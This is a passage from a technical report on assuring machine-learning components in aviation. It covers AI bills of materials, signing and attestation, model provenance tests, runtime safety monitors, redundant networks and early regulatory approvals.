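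| Supplier B's runway network | Training data: withheld | Unknown | 20 |

If each aircraft carries only one of these networks, the manufacturer has 175 aircraft to examine and 90 that it can leave alone. It cannot classify the last 20, because Supplier B declared nothing. It can ask Supplier B whether the network's training data included Winter 3. The supplier may be willing to answer that without revealing its other data. Until it gets an answer, the cautious course is to treat those 20 aircraft as affected and forbid using the display over snow.

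Even an honest "no" could be wrong. If Supplier B's engineers cropped the pictures or saved them in another format, their copy has a different hash, so a search for the original hash will not find it. Records therefore need to list what each dataset was derived from, as well as its hash.

The search identifies the networks that the bad labels could have influenced, but it can't show whether the labels did any harm. The manufacturer still has to test each network on correctly labelled pictures of snow. It should also check the records to see whether any of the test pictures came from Winter 3, because the original tests may then have counted wrong outlines as right.

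### The G7 list

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published a list of what an AI bill of materials should contain. G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sets out 50 elements in seven clusters, to be added to those of an ordinary SBOM:

| Cluster | Elements |
|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Author, version, format name, format version, author's signature, tool name, tool version, stage of development at which the author made the list, timestamp, dependency relationships |
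| System (9) | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, intended application area |
| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input and output properties, training properties, licence, external references |
| Datasets (10) | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationships, licence |
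| Infrastructure (2) | Software; hardware, as a link to a hardware parts list |
| Security (4) | Controls, compliance, policy information, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators (2) | Security metrics, operational performance |

The agencies call these elements minimum but not mandatory. In its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI expects the document to change as the technology develops.

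The dataset cluster would serve an assessor well because its provenance element covers the data's sources, collection methods, processing and labelling, and the method of generation if the data are synthetic. The model cluster is weaker for a recall because it has no separate element for the parent model. The parent belongs under "model description", together with capabilities and known limitations, although an author can also list it among the dependency relationships. If one supplier names the parent in prose and another enters it as a link, a search program may find only the link.

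The list is also not designed for safety certification. Its operational indicators are measures such as uptime and response time, and no element covers the network's error rate on its task. The working group considered an element for how much autonomy a system has but left it out, partly because countries may address autonomy in their own safety requirements.

### CycloneDX, SPDX 3.0 and TAIBOM

The G7 list specifies what to record but not the file format. The two dominant formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX came from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and SPDX came from the Linux Foundation, where its early purpose was to track licences. BSI (2025), a technical guideline from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, raised its minimum versions to CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1. The Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM), by Safronov and colleagues, is a newer British research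 project.

| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 | TAIBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A component with a model card attached | A package with AI fields, such as limitations and training information | A trained system, linked to its weights, settings and code |
| Dataset | A component of type "data" | A package with dataset fields, such as size and known bias | A dataset object, which can be grouped with others into a pack |
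| Link from model to data | The model card can refer to datasets | Separate relationships for "trained on" and "tested on" | Each trained system refers to its data pack |
| Signature | Optional | Optional | Required for each dataset, code package and set of weights |

Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM with the two established formats and found it better in all four uses they considered, which is unsurprising since they designed it. They object that SPDX treats datasets as plain files and cannot distinguish training data from test data. That applies more to older versions of SPDX than to version 3.0, which has relationships for making this distinction. Their point about signatures is stronger, since neither established format requires anyone to cryptographically bind a set of weights to the data and code that produced it.

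TAIBOM also links each model to the software used in training. The training framework is not on board the aircraft, so a parts list for the onboard software alone would omit it. If someone later finds a fault in the framework that could have corrupted the weights, the manufacturer needs that link to identify the affected networks.

Very large datasets are awkward to sign, so Safronov and colleagues suggest signing the hashes of a sample of data blocks. If the sample covers 1% of the blocks, a change to one block has a 99% chance of going undetected, and an intruder who can see which blocks are in the sample can avoid them. Hashing every block looks more practical. At a gigabyte a second, one machine would take about 12 days to hash a petabyte (a million gigabytes), but 100 machines could do it in under three hours. The owner could then sign a single hash calculated from all the others.

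### Hashing, signing and attestation

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a code, called a hash, that begins 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit in a computer's memory. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is very good evidence that two files are identical.

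A hash printed on a download page is little help if an intruder can change both the page and the file. A digital signature solves this because making one requires a secret number. In a scheme called RSA, the signer might publish the numbers 33 and 3 and keep the number 7 secret. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the signer raises 4 to the secret power and takes the remainder after dividing by 33:

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

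The signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the two public numbers:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

This matches the hash. If an intruder changes the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. The intruder cannot make a new signature without the secret 7. Anyone could work out the 7 here, because 33 is just 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factorise in practice.

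The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. A model often consists of several files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. A user's computer recalculates the hashes, and the check fails if a file is missing or different. Publishers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an account, such as a company email address, and records it in a public log. A manufacturer could rely on such a signature even if an intruder had broken into the site that hosts the model, unless the intruder also had the publisher's key or account.

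This signature shows who signed the model, but not how they made it. An attestation records both. For the runway network, it would list the hashes of ConvNeXt-Base, Approaches 5 and Winter 3 as inputs, name run 118 and its code version as the process, and give 7c1e…40b9 as the hash of the output. Whoever ran the process would then sign the whole attestation.

How far to trust an attestation depends on who could have forged it. OpenSSF's framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades this for software builds, the process of turning source code into a finished program:

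| Build level | What the producer provides | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how it built the file, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes and lost information |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service generated and signed | Changes to the file or record after the build |
| 3 | The same, from a service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by other users or by the build's own instructions |

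A company could treat a training run as a build and apply the same levels. Someone who doubts the record of an ordinary build can sometimes repeat the build and compare the hashes. But few people could afford to repeat a large training run, and rounding differences between chips would probably give the weights a different hash anyway, so the assessor has to trust whoever signed the record.

Researchers have tried to use hardware to reduce how much an assessor must trust the supplier. Erfan and colleagues describe several such systems. Atlas, for example, records a model's history using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement about the program running inside them. Laminator and AICert also base their attestations on hardware. Such a record would be harder for a supplier to fake, but the assessor would have to trust the chip's maker,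 and outsiders cannot fully inspect these chips.

### Unaltered, from a known process, and safe

A valid signature and an accurate attestation can together show that Supplier A trained Runway outline 2.3 in run 118 on Winter 3 and that its weights have not changed since, but the model could still draw the edge of the runway in the wrong place over snow.

| Claim | What supports it | What can still be wrong |
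|---|---|---|
| The file is unaltered | A hash and a signature | The model was already faulty when its publisher signed it |
| It came from this process | An attestation from a party that the assessor trusts | The data or code that went in were faulty |
| It is safe for this use | Tests, proofs and a safety case | The evidence missed something |

Signatures support the first two claims. They help only slightly with the third, by letting an assessor use the hash to confirm that the test results belong to the file in the aircraft and not to an earlier version.

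The specifications mostly acknowledge that a signature does not make a parts list accurate. CISA treats a list's accuracy and completeness as separate questions from its signature. Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" in TAIBOM does not mean secure, and that TAIBOM depends on the honesty of dataset providers and signers. They are less careful when they present hashes as a way to detect poisoned training data. A hash can reveal changes made to a dataset after its owner signed it, but not harmful examples that were already there.

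TAIBOM has no procedure yet for withdrawing trust from a signed item that later proves faulty; Safronov and colleagues leave this to future work. The signatures on Winter 3 and on everything trained with it would still pass their checks after the data company's announcement, so a manufacturer that relied on signatures alone would not learn of the recall.

### How complete and accurate the lists are

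In their Hugging Face study, Erfan and colleagues used an OWASP tool that scores each generated list for completeness out of 100. The fields needed for a valid CycloneDX file were always present, even when the limitations and risk assessments were missing. A list can therefore pass a format check but contain little that a safety assessor needs.

The scores measured whether a field had an entry, not whether the entry was true. A list that named the wrong dataset would score as well as one that named the right one, and better than one whose author admitted not knowing which dataset was used. A buyer who set a minimum score could therefore encourage suppliers to guess.

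*Operationalising artificial intelligence bills of materials for verifiable AI provenance*, by Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, describes software that records the libraries and models an analysis actually loads as it runs, so the record does not depend on the publisher's documentation. The designers report that, in a simulated research environment, 96.2% of the software's matches between components and known vulnerabilities were correct, and that it reduced manual oversight by 63%. Such a tool can record the hash of a base model as it loads, but cannot determine what its publisher trained it on years earlier.

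Radanliev and colleagues cite research showing that different SBOM generators often produce different lists for the same software, because they read files and work out dependencies in different ways. If two lists for one product disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, so an assessor could usefully ask for a second list from another tool.

### Checking a declared parent model

An assessor who doubts a supplier's account of a model's origin can compare the model with its possible parents. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the ability to send prompts to both models. It uses short random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. (Almost any model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way, so that prompt would reveal nothing.) The score is the share of prompts on which the two models produce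 the same next token:

μ = (prompts with the same next token) ÷ (all prompts)

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test needs a baseline from control models known to be unrelated. Suppose the supplier's model agrees with the suspected parent on 460 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 330. If the true rates of agreement were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million trials. If the model had agreed with the suspected parent on only 345 prompts, the gap could easily be due to chance. The tester compares the suspected parent with every control and reports descent only if the suspected parent's rate of agreement is significantly higher each time.

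Across more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the parent–child pairs the test reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true pairs. An investigator using the test in a recall to look for 20 undeclared descendants of a faulty model would therefore find 16 to 18.

The accuracy of positive results also depends on how common true pairs are. Suppose half the pairs in a trial are true, the test finds 85% of them, and 92.5% of its positive results are correct. The test must then flag about 7% of unrelated pairs. If an authority used the same test on 1,000 pairs of which only 10 were true, the test would find eight or nine of those and wrongly flag about 68 others. A positive result would justify questioning the supplier but not accusing anyone.

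Nikolić and colleagues assumed the supplier was not trying to evade the test. Heavy fine-tuning can also hide that one model descends from another, and two unrelated models may agree because they learned from similar data. The test would need changes for a runway network, which outputs coordinates rather than words.

If the assessor has both sets of weights, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a way to control false alarms. Swapping hidden units within a layer does not change what a network does. If two models were trained independently, no arrangement of one model's units should therefore match the other model better than any other arrangement, except by luck. A tester can shuffle one model's units 999 times and measure how similar the two models' weights are each time. For independent models, the original arrangement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more similar than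 all 999 shuffled ones. More shuffles would allow a stricter limit on false alarms.

The researchers used this kind of test to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2-70B. A supplier could defeat a simple position-by-position comparison by shuffling the units before delivery, so a tester would have to match them up again before comparing the models.

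Both methods can test whether a model descends from a given candidate, such as ConvNeXt-Base, but they cannot identify a parent model that nobody thought to test. Neither can confirm that a list of training datasets is complete.

### Secrets, costs and reasons to keep the lists

The companies with the most widely used models are often the least willing to describe them. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a June 2026 memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many large developers treat training data and model lineage as trade secrets, but would keep those fields in the parts list and require suppliers to mark any they withhold as known unknowns. This at least lets buyers compare suppliers who disclose this information with those who do not. CISA allows buyers to treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential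 information.

Suppliers can also answer narrow questions without publishing everything, as Supplier B could about Winter 3. Friedman and Leiserson cite a provision in the US defence authorisation act for 2023 that requires government contractors to certify that their products contain no chips from three named Chinese companies. A contractor can do this without disclosing its full parts list, but only if it knows what is in its products.

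Collecting all this information costs money, and some of it may never help anyone. Friedman and Leiserson criticise the G7 list on these grounds. They think elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently, and that a list with no mandatory elements cannot serve as a minimum. They suggest starting with a full SBOM and 21 fields about models and datasets. They admit that some of these fields, such as a dataset's country of origin and processing history, are hard to standardise. Several of those matter most to an assessor, who needs to know how people collected and filtered the pictures.

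A parts list can also go out of date. CISA wants a new one with every version of the software, which is manageable for a runway network that is frozen between yearly updates. For an online service that changes many times a day, the agency concedes that new lists could overwhelm both suppliers and customers, and suggests that customers retrieve snapshots automatically. Friedman and Leiserson accept that no parts list can capture the state of a system that calls outside tools and data sources as it runs.

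If nobody checks the entries, a dishonest supplier can write anything. Friedman and Leiserson reply that a false entry exposes the supplier to claims for breach of contract or, in government work, to penalties for false claims, and that outside auditors can add some assurance. But legal penalties deter lies that someone is likely to discover, and an undisclosed dataset is hard to detect from the finished weights. Deterrence is therefore weakest for the information an assessor most needs.

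Buyers seldom ask for AI parts lists because there is no agreed standard for their contents and few tools can use them, so suppliers have little reason to produce the lists. Friedman and Leiserson think neither a working group nor a legal requirement would be enough alone. A working group without a deadline could talk for years, and a legal requirement imposed before the contents were agreed would leave each customer demanding a different list. They propose starting with a contract clause that obliges suppliers to keep an inventory for their own use. Officials would have 540 days to settle the minimum contents with industry, and another 180 days to make the lists compulsory in new government contracts.

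This sequence is sensible, but the memo gives no figures for what the lists would cost or how often they have helped. Friedman also led the US government's work on SBOMs, so he is not a neutral judge of their value. Weak demand may be less of a problem in certification, because an aviation authority can refuse approval to a manufacturer that does not supply adequate records, whether or not airlines want to read them.

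Defence ministries have similar power over their suppliers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises that companies interested in Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme, will need to prepare parts lists covering every component in their supply chains. This advice concerns preparation for one programme and does not show that a general rule for AI models is already in force. In June 2026, Friedman and Leiserson were still offering sample wording for AI parts lists in government contracts. They knew of more than one major contractor that claimed to be compiling such lists already, possibly in anticipation of a requirement.

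## Limiting what an opaque component can do

Nobody can explain the network, even with a complete and accurate parts list, but engineers can design the aircraft so that its safety depends less on the network. They can let a simpler component overrule the network, run two different networks and compare their outputs, or prevent the network from operating in conditions it was not built for. All three designs need some parts that engineers can certify conventionally, and each misses some failures.

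### A monitor that can take over

In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Lui Sha in 2001, an unverified component controls the system only while a simpler, verified one supervises it. A decision module checks how close the system is to the edge of a safe region and switches control to a verified fallback before the system reaches that edge. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and ASTM International's standard F3269 covers its use in aircraft.

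Suppose a network drives an aircraft along a taxiway, and the aircraft must not cross a holding line without permission. At speed v, with a reaction delay t and brakes that slow the aircraft at a rate a, it needs this distance to stop:

vt + v²/2a

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 5 + 25 = 30 metres. The monitor lets the network drive until the line is 30 metres away, then brakes unless the aircraft has permission to cross. It needs no information about how the network chose its commands.

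The manufacturer must use conventional methods to certify the monitor, the brakes and the source of the distance to the line. No command from the network can then take the aircraft over the line, so the manufacturer needs less evidence about the network for that hazard. But the rule covers only that hazard, and the network could still steer the aircraft off the side of the taxiway.

A cautious monitor also interferes more often. If the manufacturer must assume a wet surface and braking of only 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance rises to 55 metres, and the monitor will brake in many cases that the network would have handled well. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck in *Synergistic Simplex*. They propose letting monitors use the network's outputs, which run-time assurance normally prohibits, and derive conditions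 under which the safety guarantee still holds.

The fallback must also be safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the result of each driving command several steps ahead. If the result would be unsafe or would prevent the vehicle from completing its task, the monitor rejects the command and makes the vehicle slow down and follow its lane. So far, the monitor has been tried only with a rule-based planner, not a learned one. Slowing down is a reasonable fallback for a car, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback must be able to fly it.

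### The airport sign reader

The braking rule works because the monitor gets a reliable distance to the line. If the aircraft has to find the line by reading signs beside the taxiway, the monitor needs a way to detect a misread sign, and there is no formula for detecting one.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, worked through this problem with a hypothetical Runway Sign Classifier, which finds airport signs in pictures from a forward-facing camera. They considered three uses:

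| Use | What the system does | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads signs out to the pilot, who can also see them | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the crew about signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if they do not react | C |
| Autonomy | Tells a self-taxiing aircraft where it is and what the signs say | B or A |

For the level D version, they trained one network, YOLOv2, to draw a box around each sign and classify it as a mandatory instruction or information. Ordinary character-recognition software then reads the text. They generated about 1,000 pictures with the flight simulator FlightGear, kept 500 of them, and took about 50 real ones from sources such as cockpit videos on YouTube. Average precision on the test pictures was above 99%, against a requirement of 95%. By the 3/p rule, even a perfect score on roughly 200 test pictures could rule out only error rates above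 about 1.5%, which is enough to demonstrate a method but not to approve a product.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) make the argument for level D in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write code. Developers at level D do not have to trace these requirements. The 11 development and verification objectives in their analysis concern things that people can write, review and test. They concluded that the sign reader could meet all 11, although they left out steps such as loading the code on the aircraft's computer because conventional methods already cover them.

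At level C, developers do have to trace low-level requirements and show that the tests cover them. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, therefore added a second network and a monitor:

| | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Network | YOLOv2, which finds signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations, then classifies them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
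| Source of training pictures | FlightGear | X-Plane, another flight simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Developers | One person or group | A different one |

Both networks process every picture. If they give the same class of sign and their boxes overlap enough, the monitor passes on the first network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid, and the crew have to rely on their own eyes. The researchers argue that each network can then stay at level D while the system reaches level C. The monitor, which does only simple arithmetic, has to meet level C by conventional means, as do the camera and the software that prepares the pictures.

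They also tagged each picture with the data requirements it serves, such as snow, dusk or a distance of 10 to 12 metres, so that reviewers could check the links in both directions. They then analysed 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D, leaving out those for source code:

| How the design deals with the objective | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meets it directly | 14 | Reviewers check that the written requirements are verifiable |
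| Meets it for the trained model only | 4 | Tests show that the code complies with low-level requirements |
| Relies on the second network and monitor | 5 | Developers trace low-level requirements to high-level ones |

Dmitriev and colleagues give these totals, but in their detailed analysis they attribute only four objectives to the architecture. The fifth concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control. They write that traditional analysis would be enough to meet it, though the project did not include that work.

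Opacity makes the four remaining objectives, which include requirement traces and structural coverage, impossible or meaningless. The second network supports an argument that the system can be safe even though these objectives are not met, because if one network has some unintended behaviour, the two outputs will probably differ and the monitor will block them.

The monitor measures agreement between boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The researchers set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, not because a larger error would be dangerous. Two boxes of the same size score 0.33 when one is displaced by half its width, so the monitor would accept them.

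That may not matter much for a sign reader, where a sign's class matters more than its exact position. But there are only two classes, so if both networks misclassify a sign, they make the same mistake, and the monitor accepts it if the boxes overlap. If both miss the sign, the monitor has nothing to compare. For a system that should brake at "do not enter" signs, a missed sign may be the most dangerous failure. The paper does not report how often both networks were wrong together, and the value of the second network depends on that figure.

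### How often two channels fail together

As with the two runway networks from different suppliers, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 cases fail together only once in a million if their failures are independent. But if 10% of one channel's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, they fail together at least once in 10,000 cases (0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001).

| Share of each channel's failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
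|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 cases |
| 1% | Once in 91,000 |
| 10% | Once in 9,900 |
| 50% | Once in 2,000 |

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give an approximate formula for two channels with the same small failure rate p:

joint failure rate ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The researchers measured it by training pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. With the same training pictures, the correlation was 0.71, and using different architectures or different methods of setting the starting weights made no difference. Training the networks on separate pictures reduced it to 0.58, but also made them less accurate. The average error rates and correlations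 imply the following joint failures, using the exact formula because these error rates are not small:

| | Same training pictures | Separate training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Each network wrong | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Both wrong, if independent | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Both wrong, from the measured correlation | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The lower correlation brought no overall benefit. A monitor that compares the networks' outputs would perform somewhat better than these figures indicate, because two networks can both misidentify one of the 26 letters and still give different answers. But their errors coincided almost completely where their scores indicated the most confidence.

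These were simple networks on an academic task, so the numbers do not carry over to airport signs, but the likely reasons for them do. A smudged letter is hard for any network, and so is a sign half covered in snow. Networks trained on similar pictures also tend to have the same gaps. The sign reader's two training sets came from different simulators, but the data requirements specified the same three airports for both. If both simulators leave out peeling paint or low sun glaring off a sign, neither network has learned to handle it.

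Using different sensors should help more. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated this by giving networks different views of three-dimensional digits, which lowered the correlation further but still left it too high to treat the networks as independent. Training networks to make different mistakes could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

Engineers cannot assume that the correlation is low, and showing that it is takes a lot of testing. In the example above, they would have to show that ρ is no higher than about 0.001 to claim a joint failure rate of around one in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes at least 2.7 million test cases. Testing the pair directly would take about 3 million cases without a joint failure, so the second channel barely reduces the testing needed.

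Conventional software has a milder form of this problem. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that separately developed programs can be considerably safer together than alone, but usually by less than if their failures were independent. Experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others had the same result. Identical copies are worse, because a fault in one is in all of them. In the North American blackout of 2003, backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems.

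Researchers are still working out how to measure the reliability of object detection that uses several channels. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two new metrics for it. Until manufacturers can measure shared failures in the real product, an assessor will know that "dissimilar" channels were built differently, but not how often they will fail together.

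### Rejecting unfamiliar pictures

A manufacturer can also try to reject pictures that the network is likely to get wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three checks on a network that finds runways in simulated landing pictures:

- A domain rule uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits of a normal approach.
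- A picture check measures brightness, colour saturation, variety and the amount of edges, and rejects a picture if any of these is far from the usual values in training.
- An internal check compares activity near the network's output with the activity recorded when it correctly found runways in training.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test pictures, by a strict standard that required the box to match the runway closely.

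| Check | Wrong answers blocked, share of all pictures | Right answers blocked, share of all pictures | Share of blocked answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain rule | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Picture check | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal check | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The three checks together cut undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all pictures, but they blocked 41% of the pictures. Blocking that many at random would have reduced undetected errors to 12%. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the pictures that passed all three checks.

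Only the internal check was much better than chance at picking out errors. The domain rule has a different purpose, to enforce the limits in the manual. It is also the easiest to certify, because engineers can verify a written rule and the sensors that supply its inputs. The others take their limits from training data, so an assessor has to ask again whether those data were adequate.

The picture check was much more useful on damaged pictures, but it can detect damage only if the damage changes one of the four properties it measures. It rejected every picture with a moderate out-of-focus blur, 42% of which the network got wrong. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, the network got 39% of the pictures wrong, and the check let most of those errors through.

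None of these checks reliably catches the network's errors on ordinary-looking pictures well inside the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks still block too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems. The network's own uncertainty estimates cannot reliably catch these errors either, because they get worse when the inputs differ from the training data, according to research cited in *GURU*.

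### Overarching Properties in a level A design

If a design relies on monitors and redundancy instead of traces, the manufacturer needs another way to argue that it is safe. The FAA's Overarching Properties are one candidate. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the report and published it in July 2026, but it is not FAA policy.

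The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own input filter and network, which calculates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. The flight management system combines the three results and instructs the autopilot. The researchers assume level A, because a failure could be catastrophic.

| Property | What the developers must show | How the report applies it |
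|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements capture what people want | Requirements also cover the training data, and a filter keeps the network within the conditions it was trained for |
| Correctness | The component meets those requirements | Engineers test the trained network and its installed version on data kept separate from development |
| Innocuity | Anything extra has no unacceptable effect | Engineers list the ways the component could contribute to a hazard and provide a safeguard for each |

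Innocuity is the hardest property to argue for a network, because it is generally impossible to identify which parts of the network don't trace to any requirement. Paul and colleagues accept this, so they argue about failures instead. They count a wrong answer to a normal image as a failure even when the network performs as well as expected. This is sensible because a wrong steering command is just as dangerous whether or not anyone made a mistake.

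One safeguard requires the training data to include every known variation that could affect the network's output. Another requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three results disagree for 10 cycles in a row. This check has to be outside the network's own component, because that component has no correct answer to compare its output with.

The three networks could still agree on the wrong line, and the report lists no requirement that they differ from one another. Darkness could be a common cause of such errors. The example network's average squared error was four to six times as high on night-time pictures as on those taken in other conditions, and nightfall affects all three cameras at once.

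Announcing a failure still leaves the aircraft without steering data, which the report's hazard assessment rates as catastrophic, just like wrong data. A pilot may be able to take over, but the report also considers a version with no human supervision, which would need another source of guidance.

Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that a list of failures is complete, and that it is usually impossible to tell from the training data alone whether an answer to a new picture is right. They also leave open how to define an abnormal picture for the filter, how to estimate a network's probability of failure, and how to detect its failures in operation. A level A approval would need answers to all three questions. The report provides a clear structure for a safety argument, but most of the evidence for that argument does not yet exist.

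### When no rule can recognise a wrong answer

The main objection to monitors is that engineers have to specify what a wrong answer looks like, which is as hard as completing the requirement that nobody could finish writing for the network. Dario and colleagues note that vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, and that rules about the activity of individual neurons have little bearing on safety. A rule that caught every missed pedestrian would itself be a pedestrian detector, and engineers could install it in place of the network.

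Engineers can sometimes avoid this by giving the monitor an easier task. If Uber's test car had carried a monitor that braked for any solid object in the car's path, the monitor would not have needed to classify Elaine Herzberg. It would also have braked for some harmless objects, and its designers would have had to decide how many unnecessary stops were acceptable.

Airport signs may also allow an easier check, in which the aircraft compares its satellite position with a verified map of holding lines. This would turn the problem back into the braking calculation. But a manufacturer with a reliable position and map has less need for a network that reads signs. The network is most useful when the satellite signal fails or airport staff have put up a temporary, unmapped sign, which is also when the monitor has nothing reliable to check it against. The manufacturer can still add a second network,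 but must then find out how often both will misread the same sign.

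## What regulators have approved, and on what evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices containing AI by mid-2025, while aviation authorities have barely started to approve AI. We can compare their decisions by asking how much harm a failure could do, whether the developers froze the model, what the authority accepted in place of a trace from requirements to weights, and what it asked about data, tools and suppliers.

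| System | Possible harm | Frozen? | Evidence in place of the trace | Data, tools and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude network | Minor (level D) | Yes | Tests of the trained model against its requirements | How Collins collected its data and trained the network |
| Daedalean's traffic detector | Major (level C) | Yes | Learning assurance, tests on separate data, four audits | Records leading back to the raw data |
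| Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot | Fatal crash | Updates need the authority's review | Safety analysis, track and road tests, a fallback | A file that stays largely confidential |
| IDx-DR eye-screening software | Missed disease, possible loss of sight | Yes | A trial with 900 patients | Little public information |

Authorities have allowed Drive Pilot and IDx-DR onto the market. The FAA and Collins have agreed on a method of showing compliance. Daedalean's product has no announced approval.

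### A neural network that suggests a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to a pilot. The conventional calculation needs a lot of computing, so Collins trained a compact neural network to replace it. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is rated level D, the lowest level for functions that affect safety.

The FAA handles novel designs through issue papers, which record how an applicant will show that a product meets the existing rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and operational design domain, how its data were collected and prepared, and the tools and settings used in training. It also reported test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved as issue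 paper SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment.

In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins said on a conference panel that the company had worked with the FAA for more than a year. Ford said the function, which uses a frozen network, offered pilots nothing new and that Collins had chosen it to test the route to certification.

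Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude from the project that existing procedures can certify new machine-learning algorithms. This slightly overstates their evidence, which concerns an agreed method and not a product in service. One of the three, Darren Cofer, also works for Collins.

The project leaves the traceability problem largely unsolved. The network had to meet all the level D requirements, but these include neither code-level traces nor structural coverage, so the FAA did not have to decide what could replace them. Testing is also more practical at this level, where 3,000 hours without a failure would support the reference rate.

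Collins also had a conventional algorithm to check the network against. Engineers have no such reference for a camera that looks for other aircraft.

EASA warned in its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities that people may trust an AI system too much, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Relying on the pilot to catch errors is much easier to justify for an altitude suggested in cruise, when there is usually time to question it, than for a runway outline shown a few seconds before touchdown.

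### The traffic detector that EASA expected to certify

Daedalean's product is a harder case. It uses cameras to look for other aircraft, including those that don't transmit an electronic signal. AOPA, an American association of pilots and aircraft owners, gives the example of a glider without a transmitter descending across an aircraft's path.

AIN (2025) reported in June that the company was seeking level C approval from both authorities for two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Officials had spent several weeks at its offices and completed two of the four audits, which normally cover planning, development, verification and final compliance.

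In an interview for *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, said the company was collecting data by flying an aeroplane and a helicopter over terrain from deserts to mountains in Europe and the United States. He said the company tested the algorithm on a separate dataset after training, then locked it before loading it onto the aircraft. Periodic updates could follow, but the system would not learn in flight.

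The expected date kept moving:

| When | Expectation or report |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, says its framework allows a first certification in 2025 |
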